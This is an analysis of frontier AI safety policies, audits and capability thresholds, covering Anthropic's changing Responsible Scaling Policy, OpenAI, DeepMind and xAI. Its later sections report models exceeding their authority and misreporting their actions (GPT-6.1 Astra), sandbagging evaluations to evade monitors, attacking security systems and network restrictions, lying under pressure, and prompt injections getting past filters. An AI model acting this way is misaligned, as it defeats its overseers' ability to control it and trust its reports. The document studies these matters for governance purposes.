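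Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large developers. Many of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2% of its revenue. SB 813 also lets companies reuse suitable audits they have already paid for. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that audit rules could become "regulatory moats", which protect large companies from competitors that can't afford to comply. This would be a greater concern if a government required audits of every developer, or if several states each required their own.

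Auditors usually can't make a company fix what they find. Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A finding can still have consequences if someone else has the power to act on it. The AI Office can demand corrections or take a model off the market. California can already seek a fine when a developer ignores its own framework, and New York can do so from January 2027. But the evaluators who see frontier models most closely work under voluntary agreements, while these regulators mostly see documents. A law requiring evaluators to pass serious findings to a regulator would probably raise the chance of detection more than another round of written questions.

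## Buffers and test intervals in developers' own policies

Legislators have mostly let developers decide how often to test their models and how far below a threshold to issue a warning. Anthropic (2023) gave the clearest figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to issue a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the threshold. It has since withdrawn both figures, along with its pledge to pause when safeguards aren't ready.

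### Fourfold tests and a sixfold margin

Effective compute measures all progress as if it came from more computation. If a better training method makes a model as good as one trained with twice the compute, effective compute has doubled. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, in case fine-tuning or new tools had made a model more capable.

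Anthropic used the tests to check for signs that a model was approaching the next of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's models in 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights much harder to steal. Before releasing it, the company had to show that experts couldn't get it to help significantly in causing a catastrophe.

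If a test triggered a warning and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If the measures weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test was too sensitive, it could design a new one. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

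The sixfold gap that Anthropic called a "safety buffer" was an early-warning margin. It limited the model's capability only if the safeguards were not ready.

### Why the margin has to exceed the interval

Suppose a model reaches the threshold at 100 units of effective compute. A sixfold margin puts the alarm at 16.7 units. In the worst case, the model is just below 16.7 units at one test and has grown fourfold, to 66.7, by the next. The alarm then goes off when only a further 1.5-fold increase separates the model from the threshold.

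| Early-warning margin | Alarm level | Highest possible level when the alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 33 | 133 |
| Fourfold | 25 | 100 |
| Sixfold | 17 | 67 |
| Eightfold | 12.5 | 50 |

In the worst case, the model could reach the threshold just as the alarm goes off with a fourfold margin, and could already be well past it with a threefold margin. This is unlikely, because the model could pass the alarm level at any point between two tests. A sixfold margin typically leaves a threefold margin when the alarm goes off.

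Anthropic wanted the buffer so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. If a run uses compute at a steady rate and takes eight weeks to reach 67 units, it will reach 100 about four weeks later, which is enough time for a quick evaluation but not a long one.

Improvements outside the training run also use up the margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) informally estimates that they are equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year, or about 1.3-fold in three months. Together with a fourfold increase in training compute, this gives 5.3-fold growth between tests, just within the margin. Over six months, the improvements would contribute 1.7-fold and bring the total to 6.9-fold, exceeding the margin. The definition of ASL-3 already accounted for part of this growth, because it covered any model that could become dangerous through improvements costing less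 than 1% of its training cost.

The margin also has to allow for errors in the tests. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling of effective compute, as in the earlier example of growth between checks. The chance that the model has already crossed the threshold when the alarm goes off is then 12% in the worst case, and about 1.5% averaged over all the points at which the model might pass the alarm level. If the standard deviation is a full doubling, the figures are 28% and 9%. A sixfold margin was therefore reasonable if Anthropic's tests were fairly accurate, but the company had little evidence of how accurate they were.

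### Replacing the number with a judgement

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to make the tests more thorough. It kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold margin, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

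Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This rule can act as a margin that widens as the tests become less reliable. If Anthropic required 95% confidence, for example, a model's measured level would have to be 1.64 standard deviations below the threshold. The margin would be 1.8-fold if the standard deviation were half a doubling, and about sixfold if it were 1.6 doublings.

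But the policy didn't specify a level of confidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether a model was "sufficiently" below the threshold. An outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had tested at four times the compute, but would have found it much harder to show that the company was wrong to judge a model "sufficiently" below the threshold.

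For one threshold, Anthropic described a concrete early warning. It would watch for a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would assume that a model couldn't automate the work of a junior AI researcher until it could do those tasks. At the same time, Anthropic stopped treating early signs of self-copying as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer thought they were dangerous enough to need them.

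In its 2024 policy, Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but with more exceptions than in the 2023 version. It could use temporary measures if they gave the same assurance, and could continue training once the security measures were in place, even if the protections needed for release were not. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

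Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) repeated the promise but narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at that level didn't depend much on such thefts.

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the general pledge to pause. It separated what it planned to do by itself from more ambitious measures that it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026, incorporating changes up to July).

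| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Early-warning margin | When it must pause or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold | When safeguards aren't ready |
| October 2024 | Full tests after a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements | No number; the model must be "sufficiently below" | When safeguards aren't ready, with more exceptions |
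| February to July 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months | No number | In two situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic now has to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

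Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. Pausing would also cost it the most then, because the rival could take its customers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and the July text says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company.

The reporting schedule is looser than the old testing schedule. In 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that AI progress had been equivalent to a 35-fold increase in training compute each year since 2018. At that rate, effective compute would grow 5.9-fold in the six months between reports, using up almost all of the original margin. Anthropic can still test more often. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than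 those it has already analysed.

The thresholds have also changed, which limits how precise any early-warning margin can be. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, which a model can meet by making AI progress dramatically faster. Under the revision, the threshold isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays steady. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

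### Alarms without numbers at other companies

A developer can avoid releasing a dangerous model by testing the finished model, or by testing an earlier version and leaving enough margin for later gains in capability. Google DeepMind chose the second approach in its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines Critical Capability Levels above which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Each early-warning test has an alert threshold below the critical level, and if a model reaches it, the developer runs further tests and prepares a response plan.

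DeepMind described the gap as a safety buffer but didn't quantify it, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for its models. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind also made a weaker promise than Anthropic's at the time, saying that it might pause release or further development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. DeepMind added that its use of the framework could depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

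OpenAI has relied more on testing the model it plans to release. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company uses automated tests to find signs that a model may have crossed a threshold, and experts then investigate more thoroughly. This approach doesn't need a margin for growth, provided the company tests the final model. In 2024, however, OpenAI tested an earlier version of o1 than the one it released. That version did worse on some tests than a preview model that was already public, so the results could have understated what the final model could do.

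OpenAI also treats some models as above a threshold when it can't rule this out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took this precaution with biological risks in 2025. Like Anthropic's 2024 rule, the precaution leads to more safeguards when a company is uncertain, but outsiders can't see how much doubt the company needs before taking it.

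### Safety margins under the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show they comply with the AI Act. METR based its example company policy mainly on the code, but warns that the example may not meet every requirement. Under the example policy, a developer divides each risk into tiers, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities, and estimates when it will reach the higher tiers. It then applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels".

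The example's summary doesn't give a size for those margins. If METR has interpreted the code correctly, a company could probably satisfy it without publishing a number. The EU's AI Office would have difficulty proving that such a company's margins were too small unless the Office had its own estimate of the uncertainty.

Companies could state the buffer as a number for some of the tiers. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. A company could set its alarm at two-hour challenges, a fourfold margin. If the length of challenge that models can handle doubled every four months, the alarm would come eight months before models reached the tier. The company could then compare that with the time it needs to build its safeguards.

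Companies have a legal reason to avoid committing to specific numbers. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a vague promise is safer than a precise one. Anthropic also addresses laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, so a stricter promise in that policy may not be enforceable under those laws.

### How the policies score

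Vague language is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

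They also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion, though the score varied between areas.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last area includes how companies set their thresholds and decide how much risk to accept. Companies could improve least here by copying one another, perhaps because the methods are still immature. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, a company can't choose a margin in a principled way, because it hasn't decided how small the chance of crossing a threshold needs to be.

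Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Several policies compare a company's risks with those of its competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

The scores measure companies' written policies, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly, and one that ignores its promises could score well. The scoring also involves judgement, and the assessment predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

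### Early safeguards or weaker models

Under most of these margins, developers introduce safeguards earlier but do not limit the model's capability. For example, when a model triggers a warning, DeepMind starts work on a response, but the model can continue to improve in the meantime.

Anthropic's 2023 policy could have turned its early-warning margin into a safety buffer, because the company pledged to pause if safeguards weren't ready when the warning was triggered. The pause would have held the model somewhere between 17% and 67% of the threshold, measured in effective compute. Without the pledge, the warning would only have been a reason for the company to work faster on safeguards.

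Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, but OpenAI could continue to develop it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI said it would stop training. A firm commitment to stop gives a developer a reason to keep its models below the higher threshold, but mainly while it lacks the safeguards for crossing that threshold.

Treating a model as above the threshold when in doubt also does little to limit capability at a company with safeguards ready. A company without them has to hold the model back, which gives it a strong incentive to find that the model is safely below the threshold. The rule therefore works best for companies that have already prepared most of their safeguards.

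### Why developers set alarms that nobody required

In 2023, no outside auditor could have punished Anthropic for lacking a test interval or an early-warning margin. The buffer formula predicts almost no safety buffer under those conditions. But a developer that intends to comply loses money if it discovers too late that a model has reached a threshold, so an early-warning margin can pay for itself.

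Suppose safeguards take six months to build and each month of delay costs $20 million. If work starts only when the model reaches the threshold, the delay costs $120 million. If an alarm prompts the developer to start four months earlier, the delay costs $40 million. The developer may sometimes build safeguards before it needs them, but each correct warning saves it $80 million, a saving that a safety buffer does not provide.

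In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also says it wanted to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that a growing company would treat them as urgent. The earlier policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a cost it considers reasonable.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to have them. This could benefit Anthropic commercially, because safeguards put a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors need them too. It is also consistent with a sincere wish to make the industry safer.

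A public promise also gives a developer more to lose by breaking it. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge to pause had this effect, because Anthropic would have faced public criticism and possibly government intervention if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. In Becker's terms, the pledge increased *L*, the loss if caught. But Anthropic could reduce that loss by changing the policy before releasing the model.

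### Why Anthropic loosened its promises

Anthropic attributes much of the 2026 change to competition. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. It also expected that no single company could build some of the future safeguards alone. It cites a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

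Anthropic also had trouble measuring whether its models had crossed a threshold. It had expected crossings to be clear, but instead encountered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

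The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Ambiguity about whether a model had crossed the threshold made this incentive worse. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this argument for changing the policy. Anthropic says that in the unclear cases it faced, it took the cautious view and applied the safeguards.

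Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the company broke its commitments with this change, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and the 2024 footnote had already made its safeguards depend on competitors. But the policy's opening lines presented the promise without that condition, so people understandably took it as binding.

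The timing supports part of the criticism. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, a situation it fears but acknowledges "has not yet arisen". The pledge therefore shows what Anthropic was willing to promise when a pause seemed distant, but not whether it would have paused if that meant falling behind.

Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

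They worry more that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker commitments and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted the new approach, each could wait for the others to strengthen their commitments first.

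## What developers did when models neared a threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI have published enough about a few of their models to show how the companies act when a model nears a threshold. In every case in the table, the developer judged for itself whether the model had reached the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
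| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Could not rule it out | Activated the safeguards and released the model |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI's limit of 50% dishonesty | 71.9% | Released it anyway |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Same | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Released it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Reached | Released it, and disputed which safeguards the level required |
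| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's CB-2, for new chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to well-resourced attackers | Judged that it had not crossed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Reached | Delayed it, added safeguards and released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal standard of conduct with no published number | Failed | Cancelled the October release |

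xAI's limit and the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed concern how a model behaves, not what it can do. They still show how a company treats a line it has drawn for itself.

### Crossing with added safeguards

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a numerical threshold.

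In OpenAI's further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included some of the answers. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

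In the 27 days between the first announcement and the release, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model's reasoning. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. On tests designed to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

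Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring Astra's use of tools takes significant computing power. But a company that can prepare its safeguards in about a month would gain little from a breach and has little reason to keep its model below the threshold.

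OpenAI may have crossed the threshold before its new controls were in place. Its August conclusion concerned a model that already existed, and it then paused the activities that fell short of those controls, so some work on a possibly Critical model had been going on without them. OpenAI hasn't said how long that work went on.

The threshold was only one reason for Astra's delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's possible Critical level as reasons for strengthening safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how long the threshold alone would have delayed Astra. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its strength, although OpenAI made real sacrifices as well as gaining publicity.

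Astra looked less safe in outside testing than in OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's simulation of a very hard hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web gave the figures as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The scenarios differed, so both results may be right, but OpenAI's test alone would have reassured readers.

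OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected. This ability doesn't cast doubt on the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working attack, but it would matter much more if OpenAI reported that a similar model was below a threshold.

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. This shows that the company would accept a moderate expense under uncertainty, but not what it would have done if the same uncertainty had meant a long pause.

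### Holding a model back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or failed to report its actions accurately. OpenAI gave no scores or pass mark in these accounts, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the model failed.

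OpenAI's decision to halt the GPT-6.1 Astra launch was about the model's conduct, and Mint notes that its greater power was not the whole problem. The model was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and this persistence may have made it more likely to exceed its instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause and continue to refine the underlying model.

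OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it had a strong product to sell. Customers who hand over long tasks don't want an agent that misreports its work, and they would have noticed the fault themselves. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where people would have asked about the missing model. The company was also under pressure over another model that had got around its network restrictions on 20 September.

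In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company apparently made it alone. The case suggests that a developer will sometimes give up a release without the threat of an audit. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle faults that customers can't see, such as a missing safeguard against biological weapons.

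It is hard to find clear examples of a developer keeping a model weak to stay well below a capability threshold. Such a decision might never become public, because a company doesn't have to explain why it chose a smaller training run. A model can also be weak for ordinary reasons. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 scored below xAI's main model, Grok 4, on every dangerous capability that xAI measured, but xAI designed it to be fast and economical for programmers.

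A company can also claim that a model is below a threshold without showing by how much. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, reports that the model is below the company's safety thresholds for knowledge that could help make biological or chemical weapons. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts average about 22%. The company's December 2025 framework sets no limit for that kind of knowledge. Unless the company has since added one, nobody can calculate how far below the threshold the model is.

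### xAI's honesty limit

xAI is unusual in having set a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes, made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) repeated the limit in December.

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. A model that holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure has lied.

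xAI ran all the tests in the next table itself.

| Model | Date of results | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Original | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Original | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | Original | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | Original | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | Original | 49% |
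| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | Original | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | "Rectified" | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | "Rectified" | 1.90% |

xAI exceeded the limit almost immediately. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company argues that the result is not a serious concern because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But it acknowledges in the same document that they could, and the limit as quoted makes no exception for coding models.

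The next model, Grok 4 Fast, also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI found that an instruction to be truthful would cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without, which is still over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contradicts itself on whether the released model had this instruction.

The 49% result in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is a dishonesty rate, so the model was just within the limit. Gallagher mistakenly calls it an honesty rate in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. There are several reasons to doubt that xAI was aiming for a result just within the limit, although it looks that way.

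Chance is one possible explanation for the 49% score. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower a little over a quarter of the time. The result is therefore not enough to show that Grok 4.1's true rate was under the limit, let alone that xAI aimed for 49%.

xAI's earlier decisions also count against the idea. A company that had released a model at 71.9% had little need to squeeze the next one in at 49%. And if xAI did want to stay under the limit, it had no obvious reason to stop at 49%, since customers don't pay for dishonesty as they do for capability. The rate may be a side effect of something they do value. xAI suggested that Grok Code Fast 1 lied more partly because its training taught it to answer every request without a clearly harmful purpose.

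The original test produced six results, four of them between 43% and 49% and none between 50% and 62%. The scores seem to bunch just below the 50% limit, but they come from only four related models. xAI also published the limit at about the same time as Grok 4's score of 43%, so it may have chosen a limit that its main model already met. The scores of versions that xAI tested but didn't release would be better evidence. If xAI repeatedly stopped training for honesty as soon as the score fell below 50%, that would suggest the bunching was intentional.

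xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a 27% dishonesty rate on a "modified version" of the MASK test but doesn't explain the modification. It compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as on the original test, so the comparison probably mixes two versions. By the time of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, xAI was using "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

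That change is defensible, because an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. But it makes the old limit almost meaningless, since Grok 4.6's rate is nearly three times that of Grok 4.5 and could still grow 26-fold before reaching the 50% limit. A company that corrects a test would normally need to reset the limit too. Running the old and new versions of the test on the same model would show how much of the fall in the rate came from better behaviour.

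The new versions appeared after January 2026, when California gained the power to fine large developers that break their own frameworks. xAI then had more reason to avoid another result above 50%. But it may simply have improved both the model and the test, and the published scores fit either explanation.

The December framework has a second numerical limit, which requires xAI's models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A month earlier, the filter protecting Grok 4.1 had missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost none in chemistry. When the questions came with a prompt injection, which is text designed to trick the system, the filter missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. The model might still have refused some of the questions the filter missed. Whether Grok 4.1 met the limit also depends on whether prompt injections count, which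 the framework doesn't specify.

### Disputing what a threshold requires

A developer can accept that its model has crossed a threshold and still dispute which safeguards are required. Gallagher, presenting research by the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, describes such a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI classified the model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

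Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. Whoever is right, OpenAI's reading made a safeguard depend on an ability that the company couldn't reliably measure. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

Google's dispute was over whether it had to test an updated model again. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, and the mode's score on a test of abstract puzzles rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, so Gallagher suspected that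 Deep Think had already been running on the new model. A higher puzzle score is a good reason to check whether a model is more dangerous, though it isn't proof of greater danger.

Anthropic's 2026 finding on chemical and biological weapons was a closer judgement. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since helping a skilled team with known methods is easier than helping it invent a weapon. But the distinction depends heavily on the judgement of Anthropic, which would face the consequences of crossing the threshold.

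Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but he was judging his own company.

Differences between policies also affect which crossings become visible. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category in February 2026. If Anthropic built a model as good at hacking as Astra, that would not count as a crossing under its policy. OpenAI's longer list of crossings could therefore mean that it builds more dangerous models, or only that it has more thresholds.

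### Do models bunch below compute thresholds?

Bunching should be easiest to find just below compute thresholds, because developers can control precisely how much compute they use. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the European threshold by using 17% less. One planning 10²⁶ would have to cut its run by 90%, so it would probably accept the duties. Any bunching should therefore come from companies that would otherwise have slightly exceeded the threshold, not from the leaders.

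The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute that could in principle reveal a cluster of models just below a threshold. A simple test would count the models within a factor of two of the threshold. For 10²⁵, the ranges to compare are 5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵. If no developer is avoiding the threshold and models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about half should fall on each side.

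If half of the developers who would have landed just above the line cut their runs to land just below it, the share of models in the two bands that fall below the line would rise from 50% to 75%. A researcher would need about 29 models in those bands to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If only a quarter of those developers cut their runs, the share would be 62.5% and the researcher would need about 120 models. If a tenth did, the researcher would need almost 800.

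These figures assume that the researcher knows each model's compute exactly. Developers of leading models often don't publish it, so Epoch has to estimate it, and errors move models across the line in both directions. The next table still assumes that half of the developers just above the line cut their runs.

| Typical error in the estimates | Share that appears below the line | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
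| None | 75% | 29 |
| A factor of 1.4 | 60% | About 180 |
| A factor of 2 | 53% | About 1,900 |

Outside estimates that were off by a factor of two would hide even this much avoidance. Only a few companies train models near 10²⁶ operations, so no database of these estimates is likely to contain enough such models. It is still unknown whether models bunch below either threshold. A regulator with developers' exact figures could find out from a far smaller sample than outsiders would need.

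A cluster of models near a threshold would also need careful interpretation. Training costs rise with compute, so there are fewer large runs than small ones, and slightly more models should fall below any threshold than above it. Better training methods and heavier use of inference can also make training runs smaller. Someone who rounds uncertain compute estimates to 10²⁵ could create a cluster by accident.

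If developers are avoiding the threshold, there should be a sudden gap in the number of models just above it, rather than the gradual decline that cost and better methods would produce. The gap should also appear only after developers learned of the rule, and only among those who sell where it applies. A cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP among companies with no European customers would need another explanation.

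Some models are small for reasons unrelated to regulation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a family of protein-design models and puts the training compute of the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That is probably too high. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data, which gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for this version and 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest, with 98 billion parameters. By either estimate, ESM3 is well below the 10²⁵ threshold, probably because it learns from proteins rather than from most of the internet.

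Compute isn't the only factor that determines whether the European rules apply. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a general-purpose model to generate language, so a protein model such as ESM3 may be exempt however large it is. The Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that stops just below that threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding the systemic-risk duties, which makes stopping there less attractive.

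### The missing test of audit frequency

None of these cases can show how often a regulator needs to audit. The 2025 decisions came before California's law and before the EU could enforce its own, and the 2026 decisions came while both laws were new and almost untested. New competitors, public incidents and better tests may also have influenced developers during this time. For example, xAI's results improved after California's law took effect, but without a visit from a Californian auditor.

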